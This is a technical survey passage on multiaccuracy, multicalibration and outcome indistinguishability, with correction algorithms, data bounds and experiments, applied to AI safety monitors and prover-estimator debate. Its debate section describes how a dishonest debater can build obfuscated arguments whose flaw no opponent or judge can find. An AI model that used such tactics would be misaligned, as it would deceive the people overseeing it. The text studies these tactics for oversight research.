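This is the multiaccuracy condition with weighting $D(x,1)-D(x,0)$. Conversely, a test that outputs 1 when a question is medical and its answer is wrong produces the weighting for medical questions. Outcome indistinguishability against tests that receive only the input and the outcome is therefore multiaccuracy for a matching class of weightings.

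The test can also receive the prediction. In the table above, a test that outputs 1 for wrong medical answers has no advantage, because the errors at the two estimates cancel. A test that outputs 1 only for wrong medical answers with an estimate of 30% has an advantage of 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.025. Multicalibration rules out such an advantage. The proof splits a test's advantage into small pieces.

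Suppose the predictor can output $m$ different values. The proof uses a form of multicalibration close to the original one, which limits the error in each slice of a group separately. For every group $S$ in the class, and every value $v$ that at least a fraction $\alpha/m$ of the group receives,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v,\; x \in S\,] - v\,\big| \le \alpha.$$

Take any test $D(x,b,v)$, where $b$ is the outcome it receives and $v$ the prediction. For each pair $b, v$, let $S_{b,v}$ be the set of inputs for which it outputs 1. The test's advantage is then

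$$\Big|\sum_{b,v} \big(\Pr[y=b,\, p(x)=v,\, x\in S_{b,v}] - \Pr[\tilde{y}=b,\, p(x)=v,\, x\in S_{b,v}]\big)\Big|.$$

Each term's size is the probability of landing in its slice times the gap between $v$ and the actual rate of outcome 1 there. Multicalibration keeps this gap below α in every slice that meets the size condition. For a fixed outcome $b$, the slices do not overlap, because each input has only one prediction, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The slices that meet the size condition therefore contribute at most α for each of the two outcomes, or 2α in all. Each remaining slice has probability below $\alpha/m$, and there are at most $2m$ of them, so together they add at most 2α. The advantage is therefore at most 4α, and a predictor that is multicalibrated with α = ε/4 is outcome indistinguishable with error ε.

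The class of groups must include every set $S_{b,v}$, which makes $2m$ groups for each test. Checking whether an input belongs to one of these groups takes one run of the test, so the groups are no harder to compute than the tests.

The converse also holds, but with a large loss in accuracy. To get multicalibration with error α on groups as small as a fraction γ of all inputs, Dwork, Kim and colleagues need outcome indistinguishability with error $\alpha^2\gamma/m$, where m is the number of possible predictions. For α = 0.1, groups of 1% and ten possible predictions, that error is 0.00001. A seemingly strict bound on advantage can therefore allow large calibration errors in small groups.

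### Four levels of access

Dwork, Kim and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival, and they distinguish four levels of access the board might have to the program. The last column below gives a predictor size that is always enough to pass the board's tests, where $s$ is the size of the tests, $q$ is the number of queries each test makes, and $d$ is the number of bits in an input.

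| Access | What the test can use | Equivalent notion | Sufficient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The input and its outcome | Multiaccuracy | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample | Also the prediction for that input | Multicalibration | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle | Also predictions for any other inputs it asks about | None; stronger than multicalibration | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code | The predictor's full code | None; can simulate all the others | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

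The bound for code access assumes tests whose size is a fixed polynomial in $d$ and the length of the code.

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the process behind the real outcomes is, so a predictor of modest size can pass every test in the class even if nobody could compute that process. For ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the predictor is 100 times the size of the tests with sample access, and $2^{100}$ times their size with oracle access and two queries per test. The oracle-access factor is so large because the construction corrects the predictor in rounds, and each round replaces every query in a test with a copy of the current predictor, which multiplies the size by the number of queries per test, $q$.

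Some growth of this kind seems unavoidable. Dwork, Kim and colleagues divide the inputs into sections and let the outcomes in each section depend on a harder problem than in the section before. Their main example is counting cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other. The cliques get larger with each section. A test can check an answer about cliques of one size by querying the predictor about cliques one size smaller, so it can check computations that it could not carry out itself. A predictor that passes all the tests must therefore be able to solve the hardest problem. If clique counting is as hard as most researchers believe, no predictor whose size is a fixed polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε can pass them all.

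Query access is more powerful than sample access because a test can choose its queries in response to the sample. If a test must make all its queries before seeing the sample and keep only a short summary of the answers, sample access is enough, because the class can include a separate test for every possible summary. Dwork, Kim and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk-prediction software should be able to query it, not just receive a record of its past predictions. The same argument applies to anyone who audits an AI system from its logs. Code access matters for another reason, since it can support guarantees against attackers stronger than those in the class.

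All four definitions give the test one sample. A test with $n$ samples has an advantage of at most ε if tests with one sample have an advantage of at most ε/n. For 1,000 samples and ε = 0.01, the one-sample limit is 0.00001. At that limit, even the moderate bound for sample access allows a predictor $10^{10}$ times the size of the tests.

### Calibrated multiaccuracy

The predictor in the table of medical and legal questions satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy, a requirement between multiaccuracy and multicalibration that Gopalan, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2023). The predictor must be multiaccurate on every group in the class but calibrated only on the population as a whole. Their algorithm alternates between enforcing these two conditions, and needs little more computation than multiaccuracy alone and much less than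 multicalibration.

*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much calibration adds to multiaccuracy. Even if the class contains a yes-or-no rule that predicts errors correctly 75% of the time, a multiaccurate predictor may contain no information about the errors, so no way of processing its estimates would help. If the best rule is right 90% of the time, multiaccuracy guarantees only 80% accuracy. If the predictor is also calibrated, rounding its estimates to yes or no does at least as well as the best rule in the class. A safety monitor that is only multiaccurate could therefore miss failures that a simple known rule catches.

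Their other main result concerns functions that are hard to predict. If every simple procedure errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs, there is a set containing a fraction 2δ of the inputs on which simple procedures can hardly beat guessing. Multiaccuracy yields a set half that size. Multicalibration yields the full size but requires the function to be hard for procedures of size around $1/(\varepsilon^{12}\delta^{6})$, where ε is the edge over guessing that remains. A slightly modified calibrated multiaccuracy also yields the full size and needs only $1/(\varepsilon^{2}\delta^{2})$. When ε and δ are both 0.1, that is $10^4$ instead of $10^{18}$. Calibrated multiaccuracy is also enough for several results about decisions, but a stronger theorem by Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, which gives hard inputs within each piece of a partition, still relies on full multicalibration.

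The saving in data is smaller. Multiaccuracy with error ε takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that calibrated multiaccuracy takes at least about $1/\varepsilon^{5/2}$, even with a single weighting, if the predictor may not randomise its estimates. Checking calibration requires many examples with the same estimate, so the predictor can use only a few distinct values, but multiaccuracy may require estimates that vary finely with the input. For multicalibration, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples are necessary and sufficient. At ε = 0.01, again without constants, the three rates give 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 examples.

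The last figure applies when the number of groups grows, even slowly, as ε shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, a developer can sort the inputs into cells by group membership and predict the average outcome in each cell, which takes only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

Multicalibration takes more examples because it involves so many tests. According to Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, passing any finite set of $T$ tests takes about $\log T/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Multicalibration amounts to one test for every group and every way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the possible predictions. With about $1/\varepsilon$ possible predictions, there are about $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ ways to assign the signs, and taking the logarithm of that number gives the extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$. A developer who needs only some of these tests can leave out the rest and use fewer examples.

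The problem is worse when there are more than two outcomes. For ℓ outcomes, Dwork, Lin and colleagues' best bound on the number of examples grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{\ell}$, which is ten billion for ten outcomes and ε = 0.1. This makes that method impractical for full multicalibration of a language model's next-word probabilities. A predictor of whether an answer is wrong or a response is harmful avoids this growth because it has only two outcomes.

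### Averages and single predictions

All these guarantees are averages over an input distribution, so they do not ensure that any single prediction is right. As with any bound on average advantage, errors on a rare enough group barely count towards multiaccuracy, or towards multicalibration when it is defined by average error. Multicalibration with a separate error limit for each slice protects small groups better, but it exempts the smallest slices. If the inputs in deployment come from a different distribution, the guarantees may not hold.

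Even perfect calibration does not determine the chance of rain on a given day. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated predictor can predict 60% and another 30%, because each is right on average over a different set of days.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues considered a stricter definition, in which the test receives a real outcome together with either the true probability or the predictor's estimate, and has to distinguish the two cases. They found that when outcomes are nearly certain given the inputs, any predictor that passes one very simple test must be close to the true probabilities on average. In general, no efficient method can learn the true probabilities that well, so the stricter definition is unusable.

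Their example shows how far from the truth an outcome-indistinguishable predictor can be. Half of all individuals are certain to have outcome 1 and the rest are certain to have outcome 0, but no efficient procedure can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that assigns probability 1/2 to everyone passes every efficient test but is off by 1/2 for every individual. If the outcome were harm from an AI system's proposed action, such a predictor would give the correct overall rate of harm but wouldn't help decide which actions to block.

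## Training a predictor that passes every test in the class

A simple procedure can turn any predictor into one that passes every test in a chosen class. The procedure finds a test that the current predictor fails, changes the predictions to remove that failure, and repeats. It can reasonably start with a predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone, even though that predictor would fail some test in most problems.

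### The correction algorithm

A test's advantage equals $|\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y-p(x))]|$ for the weighting $c(x) = D(x,1)-D(x,0)$, which lies between −1 and 1. Given a class $\mathcal{C}$ of such weightings and an allowed error ε, the algorithm for multiaccuracy has four steps:

1. Start with any predictor, for example $p(x) = 1/2$ for every input.
2. Search the class for a weighting $c$ with $|\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y-p(x))]| > \varepsilon$. If there is none, stop.
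3. Replace $p(x)$ with $p(x) + \varepsilon c(x)$ if the expectation is positive, or with $p(x) - \varepsilon c(x)$ if it is negative.
4. Clip any prediction below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the predictor is multiaccurate, because the search has found no violation. It remains to prove that it does stop. Write $p^*(x)$ for the true probability. Gopalan and Hu recall that the mean squared error splits into two parts:

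$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p(x))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p^*(x)-p(x))^2] + \mathbb{E}[(y-p^*(x))^2].$$

The second part comes from the randomness of the outcomes, and no change to $p$ affects it. Suppose the search finds a weighting with a positive expectation (if it is negative, use $-c$). Since $y$ averages to $p^*(x)$, the correction lowers the first part by

$$2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)(p^*(x)-p(x))] - \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)^2] > 2\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2.$$

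Clipping can only bring a prediction closer to $p^*(x)$, because $p^*(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon^2$ corrections. For ε = 0.01, the limit is 10,000. If every prediction starts at 1/2, the starting error is at most 1/4 and the limit drops to 2,500.

The limit does not depend on the number of tests or on how complicated the true probabilities are. The finished predictor is the starting predictor plus a list of corrections, so computing a prediction requires running at most one test per correction. This is why the predictor has the size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ given earlier for tests of size $s$ that cannot query the predictor.

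For multicalibration, the search measures a group's error separately at each prediction and adds up the absolute values. If the total exceeds ε, the correction raises the group's predictions by ε where they are too low on average and lowers them by ε where they are too high. The gains at the different predictions add up, so each correction again lowers the mean squared error by more than $\varepsilon^2$, and the same limit holds. A correction also changes which inputs share a prediction, so it can break calibration that held before. The algorithm may therefore have to correct the same group many times, but it never returns to an earlier predictor, because every correction lowers the squared error.

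In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) set a stricter target, which limits the error to at most α within every slice of a group, except slices that are too small. If every group contains at least a fraction γ of the inputs, their algorithm makes on the order of $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ corrections, compared with $1/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ for the multiaccuracy version. With α and γ both at 0.1 and constants left out, that is 100,000 corrections instead of 1,000. A slice may hold as little as $\alpha^2\gamma$ of all inputs, so moving its predictions by about α may lower the mean squared error by only about $\alpha^4\gamma$.

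### An example with four cells

Suppose the earlier predictor of errors in an AI system's answers takes as input whether the question is medical or legal and whether the answer cites a source, and each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of all answers. The class contains four groups (medical, legal, with a source and without one), and ε is 0.02.

The corrections below use the longer step in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm, which adds a group's whole average error to its predictions. If the group makes up a share $w$ of the inputs and its average error is $\delta$, the step lowers the mean squared error by $w\delta^2$. This reduction is at least $(w\delta)^2$, so it still exceeds $\varepsilon^2$.

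| | Medical, no source | Medical, source | Legal, no source | Legal, source | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1600 |
| Starting prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 |
| Medical: add 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2300 |
| Legal: subtract 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1850 |
| No source: add 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.1738 |
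| Source: subtract 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.1625 |
| Medical, each prediction separately | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.1613 |
| Legal, each prediction separately | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.1600 |

At the start, medical answers are wrong 70% of the time, but the predicted rate is 50%. They make up half of all answers, so the test for wrong medical answers has an advantage of 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, well above 0.02. After four corrections, the average prediction is right for all four groups, so the predictor is multiaccurate. Every prediction is still off by 0.05, but the errors cancel within each group, as in the earlier table. The multicalibration error is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.025, also above 0.02, so the algorithm makes two more corrections.

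A multicalibrated predictor does not always match the true rates. If the true rates were 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90, each of the four groups would average 0.50. The starting prediction of 0.50 would pass every test, so the algorithm would stop without making a correction, leaving every prediction off by 0.40. A test for errors in medical answers without a source would detect this, but the class does not include that combination.

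### The same procedure as a game

*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) describes multicalibration as a repeated zero-sum game. In each round, a learner chooses a predictor, and an auditor chooses a group, a range of predictions and a direction of error. The auditor's payoff is the size of the predictor's error there.

A player's regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by choosing the best single option in every round. A no-regret strategy has an average regret per round that shrinks towards zero. Hedge, a standard no-regret strategy, chooses each of $k$ options with a probability that falls exponentially with that option's accumulated loss. Its total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln k}$.

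In the correction algorithm, the learner plays a no-regret strategy and the auditor answers each predictor with the worst violation it can find. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the predictor from at least one round must then be good enough. If both players use no-regret strategies, the solution is a predictor that picks at random among the predictors from all the rounds. This usually takes less data because the auditor no longer has to find a best response every round, but the same input can receive different predictions at different times. In the third arrangement, the auditor plays a no-regret strategy and the learner sees the auditor's choice before responding. This works even if an adversary chooses the data. Researchers had developed and analyzed these methods separately.

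Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth explain the third arrangement as a bet. An opponent bets that the predictor will fail, spreading its bets over the tests and shifting towards those that have paid off. The learner sees the bets and solves a small linear program to find a random prediction that leaves the opponent with no expected gain whichever outcome occurs. A no-regret opponent must do nearly as well as if it had always bet on the most successful test, so no test can have succeeded by much. Each round uses one example, which gives the earlier figure of about $\log T/\varepsilon^2$ examples for $T$ tests.

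Training this predictor is the earlier game between a system and a tester, with real outcomes as the reference. Here the proof bounds how far from equilibrium training stops and gives the number of rounds needed to reach that bound, whereas the training games for language models had no such bound. The proof relies on the learner being able to change its predictions on any set of inputs without affecting the rest, which a neural network in training cannot do.

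### How much data the corrections need

In practice the algorithm has to estimate each average from examples. For multiaccuracy with a fixed class, a developer knows in advance every group whose average outcome will matter. The chance that a sample gives a misleading average for any one group falls exponentially as the sample grows, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, and squaring the number of tests doubles the data needed.

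This argument fails for multicalibration. The slices that need checking depend on the current predictions, which depend on earlier answers from the same data, so the algorithm can end up fitting chance patterns in the sample. Drawing new examples for every correction would avoid the problem, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues estimate that the most naive version would need about $\log|\mathcal{C}|/(\alpha^6\gamma^6)$ examples. They instead reuse the data and restrict what the algorithm can learn from it. The algorithm submits its current average for a slice and receives either confirmation that it is close enough or a slightly noisy correct value. The noise limits the influence of any one example (a property called differential privacy), which ensures that accuracy on the sample carries over to new inputs. This takes about $\log|\mathcal{C}|/(\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2})$ examples. With α and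 γ both at 0.1, and leaving out the logarithm and constants, the requirement falls from $10^{12}$ to $10^{7}$.

Later algorithms need far fewer examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts earlier results to a common measure and gives about $1/\varepsilon^7$ examples for the original algorithm, $1/\varepsilon^4$ for several game-based ones, and the optimal $1/\varepsilon^3$ for the best. At ε = 0.1, these are ten million, 10,000 and 1,000. At first, the best rate required random predictions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reports that Noarov and Roth have since removed the randomness, using about $1/\varepsilon^3 + \log|\mathcal{C}|/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so the size of the class now affects only the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term.

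For an infinite class, such as all neural networks of a given shape with real-valued weights, the logarithm of the class's size is infinite and gives no useful bound. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace it with the fat-shattering dimension. This is roughly the largest number of inputs on which members of the class can produce every pattern of clearly high and clearly low values. They prove that the amount of data needed for outcome indistinguishability depends on this dimension, and they give a matching lower bound.

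### When the search is intractable

The stopping proof shows that a predictor of moderate size passes every test in the class. Finding it can still be difficult, because the algorithm has to search the class for a violation before every correction, and once more to confirm that none is left.

In a circuit of 100 gates that reads 100 bits, each gate has one of three types and at most 200 places to take each of its two inputs from. This gives at most 120,000 choices per gate and about $10^{508}$ circuits. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 1,170, so about 12 million examples would be enough for multiaccuracy with ε = 0.01, but there are far too many circuits to try one by one.

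A better search would exploit the structure of the class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this search amounts to the known problem of weak agnostic learning. An agnostic learner looks for a rule that fits the labels about as well as the best rule in a class, without assuming that any rule fits well. A weak agnostic learner only has to find a rule with at least a small correlation with the labels whenever some member of the class has a substantial one. To use such a learner for the search, a developer labels each input with the predictor's current error, $y - p(x)$. A rule that correlates with these labels shows where the predictions are too low or too high, so the algorithm can use it to correct the predictor even if the rule is not in the class.

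The reverse also holds. If some member of the class correlates with a set of labels, a predictor trained to be multicalibrated on those labels must correlate with them too. Any fast method for multicalibration would therefore give a fast weak agnostic learner, and researchers conjecture that none exists for many natural classes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. Even if that power were 0.1, a class of $10^{508}$ groups would require about $10^{51}$ steps.

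Developers who have a good search method for their class can still use it. Okoroafor assumes a solver that takes weighted examples and returns the member of the class that fits them best. With it, his algorithm needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples and a polynomial number of calls, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Earlier methods of this kind needed $1/\varepsilon^7$ or more. Using a solver instead of listing the class requires more data. When $d = 1/\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the number of examples needed rises from about 10,000 to 100,000. Okoroafor proves that for classes in this range, no method limited to a reasonable number of calls can avoid the increase.

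His last result is that, for some classes with a fast solver, estimating the multicalibration error of someone else's predictor is NP-hard, even approximately. Finding the best-fitting group is easy when the direction of error at each prediction is given, but hard when the directions must be found too. In such cases, a regulator could train a new multicalibrated predictor more easily than measure the multicalibration error of an existing one.

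Most practical searches are heuristics with no guarantee of finding a violation when one exists. When such a search finds none, the predictor has passed only the tests the search could reach, which may be a much smaller class than the one in the claim. Training against a weak adversary has the same problem.

### Ordinary training as a substitute

Neural networks are usually trained to minimise a loss such as the squared error, without searching for failed tests. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that minimising squared loss can be enough to achieve multicalibration. Their tests are networks with $k$ nodes that receive the input and the prediction. For all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ values of $n$, any $n$-node network whose squared loss is within $\delta$ of the lowest possible for that size has a multicalibration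 error of at most $\sqrt{\alpha+\delta}$.

The proof uses the correction step. If a network's error were larger than this, one correction would lower its loss by more than α + δ. The corrected predictor is also a neural network, with about $k$ more nodes. So either the original network had a loss more than δ above the best for its size, or the best possible loss falls by more than α when about $k$ nodes are added. The best loss is at most 1 and never rises with size, so it can fall that much at only a limited number of sizes.

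For tests with 1,000 nodes and a target error of 0.1, α is 0.01 (for an exact minimum) and at most 100,200 sizes are exceptions. That is at most about one in 10,000 of the sizes up to a billion nodes. For a target error of 0.01, the proportion rises to at most about one in 100. A developer can avoid the exceptions by adding a small per-node penalty to the loss.

Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training automatically produces fairness. Their theorem concerns the lowest loss that a network of a given size could reach on the true distribution. It does not establish whether a particular training method, such as stochastic gradient descent, would reach that loss, or how much data it would need. The theorem also does not apply to every kind of model. The logistic regression with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated, because correcting its predictions produces a model that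 is no longer a logistic regression. For a safety claim, the theorem is best read as a reason to expect few violations in a large, well-trained predictor, though a developer would still have to look for them.

### Experiments with explicit correction

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested that expectation in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models trained on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income and credit. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and they measured the calibration error of the worst group. Correction reduced this error almost not at all for simple neural networks. On the medical dataset MEPS, the network's worst-group error was 0.086 after ordinary training, 0.104 after correction with Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm and 0.076 after correction with Haghtalab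 and colleagues' algorithm. These differences were within the noise.

Models that started out poorly calibrated improved much more. A naive Bayes classifier's error on the same data fell from 0.287 to 0.104. But isotonic regression, an older method that ignores groups and adjusts all predictions along one rising curve, reduced the original error to 0.122 without tuning.

Correction helped more on images and text. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six cases. The largest drop, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for an image model on the tissue scans of the Camelyon17 dataset. For a small language model that detects toxic comments, the error fell from 0.060 to 0.043, though isotonic regression lowered it further, to 0.032.

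In theory a correction never raises the squared error, yet the first algorithm lowered the neural network's accuracy on MEPS from 86.4% to 83.5%. The theory assumes that each violation is real, but in small samples some occur by chance, and Hansen and colleagues found that the algorithms overfit unless carefully tuned. Correction also leaves less data for training. On a dataset of mortgage applications, networks had the lowest worst-group error when 40% of the data went to correction. Their accuracy was highest when only 10% did, about two percentage points above the accuracy at 40%.

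The largest deployment so far is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) takes a list of features instead of a list of groups and uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard learning method, to search for groups with errors. Each round fits trees to the current predictor's errors, with its predictions as an extra feature so the trees can pick out slices as well as groups. Training stops when the loss on held-out data stops falling, which guards against the overfitting that Hansen and colleagues saw. In live comparisons, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, another simple method that ignores groups, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal platform, it improved log loss on 88.7% of the models and calibration error on 86.0%. These results show that correction at this scale is practical and usually harmless, but they describe whole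 populations, so they don't measure how much the worst group's error fell.

Clean labels are often scarce, and this is probably true of labels for harm in AI outputs because expert review is slow. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies this situation on four tabular datasets, a set of face images and the same kind of toxic comments, withholding the clean labels from both training and correction. Predictors trained this way had larger calibration violations, so correction was especially useful.

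Together, the experiments support using explicit correction when ordinary training has left large errors and there is enough data to find them. They provide little evidence about rich classes of tests, because Hansen and colleagues checked at most 20 groups per dataset, and decision trees over chosen features are a narrow class compared with all circuits of even 100 gates.

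## A worked case: prover-estimator debate

Training a predictor to pass every test in a class normally requires examples with known outcomes. In AI debate the outcomes may be unknown, because debate is meant for supervising answers that nobody can check directly. Prover-estimator debate handles this by having one model assign probabilities that the other model cannot distinguish from the truth, even when neither can work out the answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the main theorem in 2025 and corrected an error in July 2026. The correction changed the definition of a stable argument, the size of one player and the theorem's accuracy guarantee.

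### Obfuscated arguments

In a recursive debate, one side supports a claim by splitting it into smaller claims. The opponent picks one of these to dispute, and the process repeats until a human can judge the disputed claim. The human checks only a tiny part of the argument, so the method works only if the opponent can steer the debate towards any flaw.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano illustrate how this can fail with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two primes. A fast primality test shows that the number is composite but does not reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none between X and its square root. Both debaters know that one of these statements is false. An opponent who could always tell which one could keep halving the range and find the smaller prime in about 1,024 rounds, but RSA encryption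 is secure only if nobody can factor such numbers efficiently. An opponent who guesses will almost certainly choose a true statement at some point, after which the dishonest debater only has to defend true statements.

The honest debater can argue that the number is composite by proving that the primality test works. The dishonest debater can reply that some step of the proof is wrong, without knowing which. A judge who checks a few steps of either argument will find them all correct.

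Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain why an error in a short proof is easier to find than a factor. They were more worried by debates between people on physics questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The debater chooses a sub-claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater argues for it and then repeats the step. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

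Honest arguments looked fairly similar. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two of them, and less than half of each contained about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument, but this loses the efficiency that made recursive debate attractive.

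### The protocol, round by round

Prover-estimator debate shifts the burden of finding the flaw to the prover. The prover splits claims into sub-claims, and the estimator only assigns probabilities to them. The prover must then show where those probabilities are wrong, which it cannot do if neither player can locate a flaw.

A debate with $d$ levels of splitting runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. The prover earns a small reward, $r^{d+1}$, if the draw matches its answer, where $r$ is a fixed number below 1.
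2. Each round starts with a current claim and the probability $p$ that the estimator has already given it. The prover states whether $p$ is too low ($a = 1$), too high ($a = -1$) or about right ($a = 0$).
3. The prover splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims. A rule $M$ that both players know, such as a majority vote, determines whether the claim is true from whether the sub-claims are.
4. The estimator assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others. A random draw from these probabilities gives a set of answers $z$.
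5. The prover earns $r^k a\,(M(z) - p)$, where $k$ is the number of levels left, and the estimator loses the same amount.
6. The prover picks one sub-claim, which becomes the next current claim.
7. When no levels are left, a human judge decides whether the final claim is true. The prover earns $a\,(O - p)$, where $O$ is 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 if not.

Because $r$ is below 1, later rounds are worth more, and the human verdict is worth most. The prover must also supply its evidence for the final claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it cannot adapt the evidence to how the debate went.

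Suppose a claim is true but the estimator has given it a probability of 60%. The prover states that this is too low and offers three sub-claims, all true, of which a majority must hold. If the estimator's probabilities for the sub-claims imply a 95% chance that a majority holds, they contradict its original 60%, and the prover earns 0.35 on average before weighting. To avoid this loss, the estimator has to keep the majority's probability at 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that at least two sub-claims are false, so the three probabilities of being false add up to at least 0.8, and one of them is at least about 0.27. The prover picks that sub-claim and repeats the procedure. The estimator can shrink its error from round to round, but it must either contradict itself or still be wrong when the judge decides.

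### Probabilities that fool the prover

Now suppose the prover is lying. It splits a false claim into ten sub-claims that must all be true, exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator can state that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim then has a probability of 90%, and the main claim has a probability of 0, so the estimator has not contradicted itself. (Ten independent probabilities of 90% would contradict it, because all ten sub-claims would then be true 35% of the time.)

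The prover still has to choose a sub-claim and a direction. If it states that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. Stating that 90% is too high reverses the signs, so the average is still zero. With $q$ sub-claims, each probability is off by only $1/q$ in most cases, and by about $1/q^2$ if the prover hides the flaw again in the next round. To earn more than zero on average, the prover would need information about where the flaw is. In the RSA-2048 example, that would mean making progress on factoring the number.

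The general requirement is outcome indistinguishability from the correct answers, with error δ. The tests are small circuits that can call the prover's strategy as a subroutine. With a few calls, such a circuit can work out which direction the prover will choose and which sub-claim it will pick, and so compute the prover's reward in any round. The reward is therefore one of the tests, and the proof needs the class of tests to be large enough to include it.

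Relative complexity measures the size of one player's strategy in calls to another's, so the class has no fixed limit on computing power. If the prover becomes more capable, so do the tests and an estimator that can call the prover.

The claim about the estimator has all five parts of a claim against a named class. The reference is the correct answers to the sub-claims. The input distribution is over the questions and the sub-claims that this particular prover writes. The class is small circuits that call the prover. These circuits can see the estimator's probabilities, and the error is δ.

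### The gradient-descent lemma

The key lemma is that an estimator of limited size can meet this requirement however hard the sub-claims are. With $q$ sub-claims there are $2^q$ possible sets of answers, and the estimator needs a probability for each. The proof starts with equal probabilities and adapts the correction algorithm for multiaccuracy. As long as some test in the class has an advantage of at least δ, the procedure shifts probability towards or away from the sets of answers that the test favours, then adjusts the results to make them valid probabilities.

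This is an instance of online gradient descent, a method for making a series of choices when an opponent picks the loss for each choice after seeing it. The loss here is the advantage of the test used at that step. A standard theorem limits the method's average regret after $T$ steps, and in this setting the limit is $3\sqrt{2^q/T}$. The correct answers are one fixed choice, and their loss is zero because no test can tell them from themselves. Every step that the procedure takes has a loss of at least δ. Therefore

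$$\delta \le 3\sqrt{\frac{2^q}{T}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \le \frac{9 \cdot 2^q}{\delta^2}.$$

For three sub-claims and δ = 0.01, the procedure stops after at most 720,000 steps.

To compute its probabilities for a new claim, the finished estimator applies each correction in turn and evaluates the corresponding test on all $2^q$ sets of answers, which takes about $2^{2q}/\delta^2$ evaluations. The 2025 bound on the estimator's size had this factor of $2^{2q}$, and the corrected bound has $2^{3q}$. A test that uses the probability of a single sub-claim may have to add up as many as $2^q$ entries, which would account for the extra factor. Because the bound grows exponentially in $q$, each claim can have only a few sub-claims.

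### Why a dishonest prover earns little

The soundness theorem turns the lemma into a limit on the prover's reward. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of strategies available to the prover, for example all neural networks of a certain design and size. For every prover strategy $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$, there is an estimator of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

that can call $A$ at each gate and limits the prover's average total reward to

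$$r^{d+1} \Pr[A \text{ answers correctly}] + \eta,$$

where $n$ is the length of the question in bits and η is a chosen error.

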